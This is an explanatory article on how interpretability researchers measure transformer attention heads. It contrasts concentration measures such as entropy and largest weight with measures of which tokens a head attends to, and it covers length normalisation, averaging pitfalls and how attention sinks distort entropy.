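# Measuring attention heads by how concentrated their attention is and by which tokens they attend to

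## What an attention head computes and what can be measured about it

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. It carries information from one position in a text to another. For each position, the head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to, mixes the information at those positions in proportion to the weights, and passes the mixture on. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, describe heads largely through these weights. Some of their measures capture how concentrated the weights are, such as whether one token gets nearly all the weight or fifty tokens get a little each. Others capture which tokens get the weight, such as the previous token or an earlier copy of the same word. Two heads can have equally concentrated weights but attend to entirely different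 tokens, even in a text of six tokens.

### One head, step by step

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front. For example, in the sequence BOS A B C D A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, a model that has reached the second A predicts the next token.

The model keeps a running vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries and starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Each of the model's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP reads from the stream and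 adds its result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the computation inside a head. With the second A as the query position, it goes like this:

1. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector at the second A by a learned matrix W_Q. The product is the query, q.
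2. It multiplies the vector at every position j by two more learned matrices, W_K and W_V, which gives each position a key k_j and a value v_j. In GPT-2 small, queries, keys and values have 64 entries each.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the number of entries: s_j = q·k_j / √d_k. These are the attention scores.
4. It sets the score of every later position to −∞. This causal mask prevents the model from using the next token to predict the next token. At the B in the example, the head sees only BOS, A and B. At the second A there is nothing left to mask, so six keys are visible, including the second A's own.
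5. It applies the softmax function, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_m), where the sum runs over all visible positions m. The results are positive and sum to 1. This list of weights is the attention row for the query position.
6. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights: r = Σ a_j v_j.
7. It multiplies r by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at the second A.

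The division in step 3 keeps the scores from growing with d_k, the number of entries in the query and the key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from.

Only the differences between scores affect the softmax, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. For one key to get a weight of 0.90 while five others get 0.02 each, its score has to exceed theirs by ln 45, or about 3.8. With 64-entry keys, its dot product before scaling has to be about 30 higher. The softmax gives every visible key a weight above zero, and the weights sum to 1. A head therefore always attends to something, even on text that contains nothing useful to it, and Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend mainly to the first token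 in such cases.

The 2017 paper describes the last step slightly differently, with the layer concatenating the results of all its heads and multiplying the combined vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding up the heads' separate outputs, because each head's result is multiplied by its own block of the matrix. Each head therefore adds its contribution to the stream independently of the other heads in its layer, which is much of the reason it makes sense to measure heads one at a time.

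### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices act only in pairs. Before scaling, the score between query position i and key position j is x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j, where x_i is the residual-stream vector at position i, so W_Q and W_K matter only through their product. The head's output is Σ a_j (W_O W_V) x_j, so W_O and W_V also matter only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) says that QK captures where information moves from and OV captures what information moves.

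A thought experiment from the 2021 paper illustrates this separation. If we run a model once, record every attention row, and run it again with those rows fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. This holds for a model with only attention layers, ignoring normalisation, because all its nonlinearity is in determining where to attend.

Any measurement of attention rows therefore measures only the QK half of the head. Two heads with identical attention rows could still push the model's prediction in opposite directions if one head's OV matrix were the negative of the other's.

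The QK circuit acts on residual-stream vectors, and after the first layer these contain information about more than the token at their own position. Induction heads depend on this. In the running example, an induction head attends from the second A to B, because B followed the first A, and raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already copied information about the first A into the residual stream at B's position. The induction head's key picks up this information, so it matches the query from the second A even though the tokens differ. A single head computes each score from the vectors at only two positions, so one-layer models of the standard design do not form induction heads. A large weight "on B" is therefore strictly a weight on B's position,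 and the information the head retrieves there may concern another token.

### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Most behaviour that interests researchers involves several heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit, in this wider sense, is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In what became the standard example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads, for instance, attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition. Name mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

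Calling a published list of heads "the circuit" for a task is a simplification, because the list is one adequate set and others may exist. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but the tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things.

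Researchers test whether a head matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes the head's output and measures the effect on the model's performance. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes only the information that varies across those texts. For example, it can remove which name the head is passing on while preserving the fact that it is passing on a name.

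Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching is more selective than ablation. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This isolates the one thing that differs between the prompts, whereas ablating the component might hurt the model for many reasons, such as that it helps to process English.

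The direction of the patch also matters. Putting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour by itself, corrupting one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the first test would conclude that neither head matters.

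### Why researchers reduce heads to numbers

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. On a text of 512 tokens, they produce close to 19 million attention weights, not counting masked positions, which is far more than anyone can inspect by eye. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it would have 1,152 heads even with only 12 per layer.

Causal tests give better evidence, but they take much more compute as models grow. In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in small models. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Instead, they scored heads in models of every size by their attention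 on test sequences, averaging each score over 10 examples. Scores like these take little compute and are often the only description that covers a whole model.

Elhage and colleagues think that trying to understand something as complicated as a neural network through a few summary statistics is very limiting, and they recommend interactive visualisations. This advice is sound for a dozen heads but harder to follow for a thousand, and the choice of statistics then matters a good deal.

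### Four heads and a shuffle

Return to BOS A B C D A, with the query at the second A. Suppose that four heads each put 0.90 of their attention on one key and 0.02 on each of the other five:

| Head | BOS | first A | B | C | D | second A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink head | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Previous-token head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 |
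| Duplicate-token head | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Induction head | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The numbers are invented and tidier than a real model's, but researchers have found heads of all four kinds. The sink head is named after the attention sink, a token that receives much attention although it carries little information about the text. The other three heads attend, respectively, to the token just before the query, an earlier copy of the query token, and the token after that copy.

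A measure is a shape measure if shuffling the six weights in a row among the six visible keys never changes its value, whatever the row. Examples are the largest weight and the number of keys needed to cover 90 per cent of the attention. If a shuffle can change the value, the measure depends on which tokens hold the weight, and we call it a content measure. The weight on BOS is a content measure. Less obviously, so is the average distance between the query and the tokens it attends to, because it depends on the tokens' positions, though not their identities. Moving the 0.90 weight from D to BOS makes this distance much larger.

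Every shape measure, including entropy, the most common one, gives the four heads the same value. Swapping the weights on BOS and D in the sink head's row produces the previous-token head's row, and similar swaps produce the other two. A shape measure does not change under these swaps, so it can depend only on the sorted list of weights, which is 0.90, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 for all four heads. Combining shape measures does not help, because a classifier given a hundred of them for this row would receive the same hundred numbers for each head.

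This result concerns one row, but a head produces a row at every position of every text. If the induction head spread its attention widely wherever the current token had not appeared before, while the previous-token head kept its attention concentrated throughout, their average concentration over a long text would differ. But that difference would depend on how these particular heads behave, and the average would still not show which tokens either head attends to.

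Similarly, content measures do not determine how concentrated the attention is. If B has a weight of 0.30, the remaining 0.70 could all be on BOS or be split evenly among the other five keys, at 0.14 each.

The division into shape and content is descriptive and does not come from an established taxonomy. Researchers mostly name individual measures and use whichever suits the question. Yamagiwa and colleagues, for example, label heads in GPT-2 small as previous-token or induction heads by their scores for those specific patterns. Some useful measures fit neither category. The copying score of Olsson and colleagues measures whether a head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. This depends on the OV circuit, so the score cannot be computed from an attention row alone.

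## Measures of how concentrated attention is

Researchers use several measures of how concentrated a head's attention is. As a text gets longer, a head can look more concentrated by one measure and less concentrated by another. Careless averaging can also make a sharply focused head look as though it attends to every token.

### Formulas and a worked row

The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ a_j log a_j, where a_j is the weight on key j. It is 0 if one key has all the weight and log n if n visible keys share it equally. For each of the four heads in the running example, using natural logarithms, the weight of 0.90 contributes 0.095 and the five weights of 0.02 contribute 0.391 in total, so the entropy is 0.486 nats, or 0.70 bits. About four-fifths of this entropy comes from the 10% of attention outside the main target, so entropy depends heavily on the small weights.

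| Measure | Formula | Range | A high value means | Example row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ a_j log a_j | 0 to log n | spread out | 0.486 nats |
| Normalised entropy | H / log n | 0 to 1 | spread out | 0.27 |
| KL divergence from uniform | log n − H | 0 to log n | concentrated | 1.31 nats |
| Largest weight | max a_j | 1/n to 1 | concentrated | 0.90 |
| Rényi-2 entropy | H₂ = −log Σ a_j² | 0 to log n | spread out | 0.208 nats |
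| Effective number of tokens | 1 / Σ a_j² | 1 to n | spread out | 1.23 |
| Top-k mass | sum of the k largest weights | k/n to 1 | concentrated | 0.92 for k = 2 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the row is from a uniform one. Its formula, Σ a_j log(a_j / u_j), reduces to log n − H when every u_j is 1/n. For a fixed n, it therefore contains the same information as entropy, but it rises as entropy falls.

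Rényi-2 entropy uses the sum of the squared weights, Σ a_j². This sum is the chance of picking the same key twice in two random draws with the weights as probabilities, which is 0.812 for the example row. Its inverse is the effective number of tokens, which is k for a head that splits its attention equally among k tokens and 1.23 for the example row. Exponentiating Shannon entropy gives another effective number, which also equals k for equal shares but is 1.63 for this row. The second number is larger because small weights still contribute to Shannon entropy, while squaring makes them almost vanish.

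Top-k mass is most useful as a curve over k, particularly for long texts, where the largest weight alone describes very little of the row. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) plots this curve for contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and finds that the top 10,000 positions hold most of the attention on average. The paper also notes that low entropy does not show that the attended positions are relevant.

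The measures can disagree when a head spreads a little of its attention over many tokens. Suppose that the example head still puts 0.90 on one key, but spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over 10,000 others instead of five. Its entropy rises from 0.49 to 1.25 nats, so it looks less concentrated. But its normalised entropy falls from 0.27 to 0.14 and its KL divergence rises from 1.31 to 7.96, so it looks more concentrated by those measures. The largest weight is still 0.90 and the effective number of tokens is still 1.23. Anyone who claims that a head "became more focused" on longer texts therefore needs to say which measure they used.

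### How easily the row would change

Another measure is how strongly the entropy changes when all the scores s_j are multiplied by the same factor β before the softmax. The attention weights are then a_j = exp(β s_j) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(β s_m) over the visible keys. The factor β is the inverse of the temperature, and the unmodified head has β = 1. E[s] denotes the average score, weighted by the attention weights.

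1. Since log a_j = β s_j − log Z, the entropy is H = log Z − β E[s].
2. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E[s].
3. The derivative of E[s] is E[s²] − E[s]², which is the variance of the scores under the attention row, Var(s).
4. Differentiating the entropy gives E[s] − E[s] − β Var(s), so dH/dβ = −β Var(s).

At β = 1, the entropy falls at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, and the KL divergence rises at the same rate. This variance is the temperature susceptibility. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) use the derivation in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* to prove that lowering the temperature never raises the entropy, because a variance is never negative.

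In the example, one key has a score 3.81 above the others, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3.81², or 1.30. It is almost equal to the KL divergence here only by coincidence. Raising all the scores by 10 per cent would increase the largest weight from 0.90 to 0.93 and lower the entropy by about 0.12 nats.

Susceptibility can distinguish rows that have the same entropy. Suppose a row of six weights has 0.50 on each of two keys and almost nothing on the rest. Its entropy is about 0.69 nats, and its susceptibility is close to 0 because the two leading scores are equal, so scaling them together barely changes the weights. A row with 0.84 on one key and 0.03 on each of the other five has nearly the same entropy but a susceptibility of about 1.4. Scaling its scores up modestly would move weight from those five keys to the first.

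Susceptibility is low both when a head spreads its attention evenly over the keys and when it attends almost entirely to one of them. The KL divergence distinguishes these cases, since it is near 0 in the first and near log n in the second. Whether the two measures together identify the heads of a real circuit has to be tested experimentally.

The susceptibility is a variance of scores, but the attention weights alone determine it, so it is a shape measure like the others. Each score equals the logarithm of its weight plus a constant, and adding a constant does not change a variance.

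### Rows of different lengths

Under a causal mask, the query at position t can attend to t keys, so the maximum entropy rises with t. The entropy of a head that always attends uniformly rises from 0 at the first position to 0.69 nats at the second and 6.24 nats at the 512th, solely because the number of keys increases.

Dividing each row's entropy by the log of the number of keys visible to it removes this growth, which is why *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) normalises entropy this way. The first row has to be excluded because it has only one visible key, and log 1 is 0, which makes the ratio undefined.

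Under a causal mask, dividing entropy by the log of the full text length makes the score too low. Over 512 positions, a uniform head has an average entropy of 5.25 nats, and dividing that by log 512 gives 0.84, although a uniform head should score 1. Dividing by the log of the full length works when every query can attend to the whole sequence. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, divides every query's entropy by the log of the tokenised sequence length to make proteins of different sizes comparable.

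The problem also arises outside language. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Its heads had 4 keys on one dataset and 35 on the other. The maximum entropy is about 2.6 times as high with 35 keys, so raw entropies from the two datasets would not be comparable.

Normalising, however, treats a head as unchanged if its entropy grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of visible keys. Many heads may work differently. A head that always splits its attention equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any length, but its normalised entropy falls from 1 with two visible keys to 0.11 with 512. Raw entropy, or the effective number of tokens, describes such a head better. Its KL divergence grows in step with log n, so this growth is a useful sign that a head keeps selecting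 a fixed number of tokens as the context lengthens.

### Why softmax attention spreads as contexts lengthen

Longer texts also change the weights themselves. The gap of 3.81 that gives the example's leading key a weight of 0.90 among 6 keys would give it 0.50 among 46 keys and 0.04 among 1,000, because the small contributions of the other keys add up in the softmax's denominator. To keep a weight of 0.90 among 1,000 keys, the gap would have to grow to 9.1.

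Veličković and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If all scores lie between m and M, the numerator of any weight is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n·e^m, so no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Attention could stay concentrated only if the scores kept growing with the length of the text, and the paper proves that they cannot in a standard transformer. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors come from a bounded region. MLPs are continuous and attention only averages value vectors, so the inputs to every later layer, and therefore the scores, are bounded too. As the text gets longer, every head that attends over all of it must eventually spread its attention out.

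The theorem constrains typical heads at ordinary text lengths but hardly constrains the sharpest ones. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The average gap was 5.69. At that gap, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7 per cent of the attention. The widest gap was 14.78, and for that head the theorem sets no limit until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens.

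They also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report its category, one of ten. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384, barely better than guessing. The attention weights visibly flattened as the sets grew. Dispersion is probably not the only cause of the drop in accuracy, because drawing more items from the same range also brings the second-largest item closer to the largest. Lowering the temperature when the entropy was high, without retraining, raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7 per cent.

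An entropy measured on short prompts therefore does not apply to long documents. Dividing by log n corrects for the larger maximum entropy but not for the change in the attention weights. Comparing heads at the same number of visible keys is safer.

### Which rows to include and when to average

A head produces one row of attention weights per query, so summarising the head with a single number requires choosing which queries to use. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) uses only the last token's row. It argues that the model combines all the preceding context there to predict the next token. It also cites earlier work in which entropy rises smoothly along the sequence, and argues that this makes the final value a stable summary. The first argument is reasonable if the behaviour of interest happens at the last position, as it does when a prompt ends just before the answer. It is weaker if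 the goal is to describe the head in general, because the model predicts a next token at every position. As for the second argument, the growing number of keys would by itself produce part of the smooth rise.

Individual heads do not all follow such a trend. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy against query position for each head. Some heads stayed at a very low value throughout, while the entropy of others shifted from query to query. A head with steady, moderate entropy can have the same average over all queries as one that alternates between sharp and diffuse attention. One would expect an induction head to alternate in this way on ordinary text, where only some tokens have appeared before. Reporting the spread of the entropy across queries alongside its mean would distinguish the two kinds of head and takes almost no extra work.

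The order of the operations matters as well. Consider a head that puts all its attention on the first of two tokens in one row and all of it on the second in another:

- Entropy first: each row has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is 0.
- Average first: the averaged row is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tokens.

The head is perfectly focused both times, but the second method gives it the entropy of a uniform one. Averaging the rows first can only overstate the entropy, because entropy is concave and so, by Jensen's inequality, the entropy of an averaged row is at least the average of the rows' entropies. Gupta and colleagues warn against this mistake and compute the entropy of every row of every sample before they average and normalise. The error can be serious for a previous-token head. Its target moves with the query, so averaging its rows over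 a whole text spreads a sharp pattern over nearly every position.

If each row counts equally, the error, meaning the gap between the two results, equals the mutual information between the choice of row and the attended position. It is 0 if every row has the same attention distribution, and it grows as the distributions differ more from row to row.

Averaging over heads has the same effect. Averaging the rows of the four example heads gives a row with 0.24 on each of four tokens and 0.02 on the other two. This row has a normalised entropy of 0.85, although each head has 0.27. Li and colleagues average the heads of a layer before taking the entropy. They use the result to rank the tokens of a model's reasoning by how diffuse the attention behind each one is, while reinforcement learning trains the model to reach correct answers. Training only on the 20 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy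 was stable, whereas training only on the highest 20 per cent collapsed in 5 of 8 runs. But a high entropy in their data can mean either that every head attends broadly or that each head attends sharply to a different token, and the layer average does not distinguish these cases.

In the same study, the correlation between attention entropy and the entropy of the model's next-token prediction was only −0.19 across 97,995 tokens. A prediction can be uncertain even when the model attends to very few earlier tokens, so diffuse attention doesn't show that the prediction is uncertain.

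### Early findings in BERT and translation models

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first papers to use entropy to describe every head in a model. It studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a text in both directions and so has no causal mask. The paper averaged the entropy of each of the base version's 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attended very broadly and typically put at most 10 per cent of their attention on any one word. If no weight exceeds 0.10, the entropy is at least log 10, or 2.3 nats. The output of such a head is roughly an average over the words of the passage and depends little on which of them matter for the current word.

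Clark and colleagues repeated the measurement using only the rows of [CLS], a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. The average entropy hardly changed in most layers, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. During training, BERT used the final [CLS] vector to predict whether one passage followed another, and they suggest that the token attends broadly to gather information from the whole input. This explanation fits the training task, though they did not test it by intervening on the heads. The choice of query can matter a lot, since an average over all 128 rows would have hidden this broad attention.

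The same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used the largest weight instead. They studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They defined a head's "confidence" as its largest weight in each row, excluding the end-of-sentence token, averaged over the tokens in a set of test sentences. They compared this with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back through the network to estimate how much each component contributed to it.

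Confidence and relevance agreed "to a reasonable extent" in an English–Russian model, where heads with high confidence tended to have high relevance. Heads that attend to a neighbouring token were among the most confident, and their largest attention weight averaged above 0.8 for every language pair. The agreement is only suggestive evidence that concentrated heads matter more, because confidence and relevance were compared visually, without a correlation coefficient, and relevance propagation is itself an estimate of importance.

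The one clear exception was the head with by far the highest relevance in the first layer, which had a low average largest weight. This head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, its largest weight fell on the rarest token in 66 per cent of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. A head's largest weight can thus fall quite consistently on the same kind of token even when that weight is modest. A researcher who kept only the confident heads would have discarded the most relevant head in that layer.

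Voita and colleagues' measure also mixes content with shape, because leaving out one particular token makes the result depend on where the weight lies. If we leave out BOS in the running example, without rescaling the other weights, the sink head's largest weight drops from 0.90 to 0.02, while the other three heads' largest weights stay the same. Many researchers still have a good reason to leave out the first token, since attention to it can dominate a head's entropy.

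### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use concentration to predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly, without needing to know what the heads do. For each row of each head they compute 1 − Σ a_j², which rises with Rényi-2 entropy and equals 0.19 for the example row. They average this over the tokens of a section of the text, such as the answer, and then over all heads. A higher average predicts a wrong answer. The method needs no training and adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

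They chose this quantity because it measures how sensitive the softmax is to its inputs. The matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores is diag(a) − aaᵀ, and its diagonal entries sum to 1 − Σ a_j². When attention is sharp, this sum is close to zero, and small changes in the scores barely change the weights. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training has "settled" such patterns, so answers that depend on them are more likely to reflect what the model learned.

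They tested this on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, with 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, the measure fell by an average of 0.0035 on the questions where the model improved most, relative to the other questions. The effect was statistically very clear but small on a scale from 0 to 1. As they acknowledge, the derivative shows only how far a pattern would move if its scores changed, and they did not measure how strongly training was pushing on those scores.

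The main experiment covered five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five datasets of trivia, multi-step questions, medicine, fact-checking and mathematics. Each method's score was its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The untrained average reached 0.736. The next best untrained method, another statistic computed from attention, reached 0.685, and asking the model to state its certainty reached 0.655. A content measure, the share of attention on the given context rather than on newly generated tokens, averaged 0.586, although it did slightly better than head entropy on trivia and fact-checking.

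The scores behind these averages differ widely between models. The three Qwen3 models scored between 0.80 and 0.82 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.73, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.54, close to chance. Llama's heads still seem to contain the information, since a simple classifier that Ostmeier and colleagues trained on the separate values of all heads reached 0.88 on trivia questions for the same model. Presumably diffuse attention accompanies errors in some of Llama's heads and correct answers in others, so the effects cancel out in a plain average. If so, the rule that diffuse attention signals an error does not hold for every head, which is a problem for the theory behind the rule.

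The trained classifier does not transfer well to other datasets either. It averaged 0.867 across models and datasets on the kind of questions it was trained on, level with a classifier that used the model's hidden states. On a different dataset, it did no better than the untrained average. It is unclear how this compares with a transferred hidden-state classifier, because the paper reports that classifier's score as 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in the appendix.

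Response length may explain part of the success. When a model reasons for longer before answering, its later rows have more visible keys, so its attention will tend to spread for the reasons above. Harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. The experiment also capped response length and removed the cut-off responses from the training data but not from the evaluation data, where they would be long and usually wrong. The untrained score failed only on Llama, the one model that did not write out its reasoning first. None of the paper's nine baselines is response length, so it is unclear how much the heads add to a simple token count.

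## Why equally concentrated heads can do different jobs

In many language models, most of the attention goes to the first token. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports that the first token's average attention weight is 0.708 across all layers, heads and query positions of Llama-3.1-8B. The shuffling test showed that a sink head and an induction head can have the same entropy. So in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, a head with low entropy may have found the token it needs, or it may be passing on almost nothing.

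### What an attention sink is

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink while looking for an efficient way to run language models on long streams of text. They stored keys and values for only the most recent tokens. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of the store. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones brought it back down.

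*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) measures how common sinks are. A position's sink rate is the share of the model's heads in which the position receives an average attention weight above 0.3 from itself and all later queries. On Wikipedia text cut into 64-token sequences, the first token's sink rate was 0.93 in Llama-2-7B and 0.98 in Mistral-7B.

Kiya and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold makes the rate depend on text length. A head with uniform attention gives the first token an average weight of 0.07 over 64 tokens but 0.34 over 8 tokens. On the shorter text it would count as having a sink, although it favours no token.

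### Why sinks form

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the widely discussed explanation that a sink receives attention because a head's weights must sum to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient sink because its value vector is usually close to zero, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves a version of this for one artificial task. A text contains BOS, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the tokens after BOS up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it has to output zero. For a model with one attention layer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

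1. Suppose that at some position other than the trigger, the head puts a substantial weight on an ordinary token.
2. The output there has to be zero, so the OV circuit must turn that token into almost nothing. Other tokens cannot be relied on to cancel its contribution, because the output must also be zero in shorter texts without them.
3. At the trigger, the head has to report the average of these same tokens, which is impossible if the OV circuit has erased them.
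4. The weight must therefore go to BOS, which has no content to report.

As the error on the task approaches zero, the weight on BOS at these positions approaches 1. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also shows that a head can solve the task without a sink if it uses ReLU, which can set every weight to zero, instead of softmax. Small trained models likewise had strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU. The proof shows that sinks are sometimes necessary, but not that every sink in a large model exists for this reason.

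It also doesn't explain why models use the first position as a sink even when it holds an ordinary word. Kiya and colleagues tested this by swapping BOS with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, BOS had a sink rate of 0.76 in its new position, and the ordinary word now in first position had a rate of 0.92. In Mistral-7B, the rates were 0.64 for BOS and 0.17 for the first position. So a token can attract a sink because it is BOS or because it comes first, and the relative strength of the two effects varies by model.

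The first token can attend only to itself, because the causal mask hides every other token, so its attention output is its own value vector. Using inputs without BOS, Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. Its sink rate rose from 0.01 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7B and from 0 to 0.51 in Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.04 to 0.15 in Mistral-7B. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key, by contrast, did not substantially reduce the sink in any of the five models they tried. The mask therefore seems to explain a large part of the first-token sink, though clearly less of it in Mistral.

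*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites two studies that disagree about what sinks are for. One treats the sink as a null position, and the other treats it as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. Leaving the sink out of the entropy loses little if it is a null position, but discards attention that the model uses if it is a staging area.

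### Entropy with and without the first token

The effect of a sink on entropy follows from a simple identity. Let s be the weight on the sink, and let H_rest be the entropy of the other weights after dividing each of them by 1 − s so that they sum to 1 again. The entropy of the whole row is then

H = h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest,

where h(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the entropy of the choice between the sink and everything else. As s approaches 1, both terms vanish, however widely the head spreads the rest of its attention.

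Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged the entropy over the heads and layers of three Llama models on educational web text, first with all tokens and then without the first:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3B | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| Llama 8B | 1.21 | 2.61 |

An entropy of 1.21 nats is equivalent to an even spread over about 3 tokens, and 2.61 nats to an even spread over about 14. The 8B model's heads look highly selective on average, mostly because of a single token, the first one. The two larger models also look more selective than the smallest one when the first token is included, but less selective when it is excluded.

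The identity gives a rough check on these numbers. If every row in the 8B model had the average sink weight of 0.708 and a remaining entropy of 2.61, the full entropy would be 1.37. The measured value is a little lower, as expected if the sink weight varies from row to row, because h(s) is concave.

In the running example, all four heads have an entropy of 0.49 nats, but dropping BOS and renormalizing the remaining weights separates the sink head from the other three. The sink head's weight on each of the five remaining tokens rises from 0.02 to 0.20, so its entropy rises to 1.61 nats, the maximum for five tokens. The entropies of the other three heads fall slightly, to 0.40. Like Voita and colleagues' confidence, the corrected entropy depends on which tokens receive the attention as well as on how concentrated it is.

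The correction has a cost, which a formula in Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, makes clear. If the sink's value vector is zero, the weighted sum of values in a head is

r = (1 − s) Σ ã_j v_j,

where the sum runs over the other tokens and ã_j = a_j / (1 − s) are their rescaled weights. The factor 1 − s works like a volume control on the head, and rescaling the weights removes it from view. Suppose that one head puts 0.999 on BOS and 0.0008, 0.0001 and 0.0001 on three other tokens, while a second puts 0.10 on BOS and 0.72, 0.09 and 0.09 on the same three. Without BOS, both rows become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both heads now look quite selective, but with the same value vectors the second head's output is 900 times as large.

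Reporting s next to H_rest avoids this problem. When averaging over many queries, weighting each row's H_rest by 1 − s also keeps rows with s near 1 from dominating the result. The formula is an approximation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also dispute that sinks are passive, because a sink's small value vector still affects the model's predictions.

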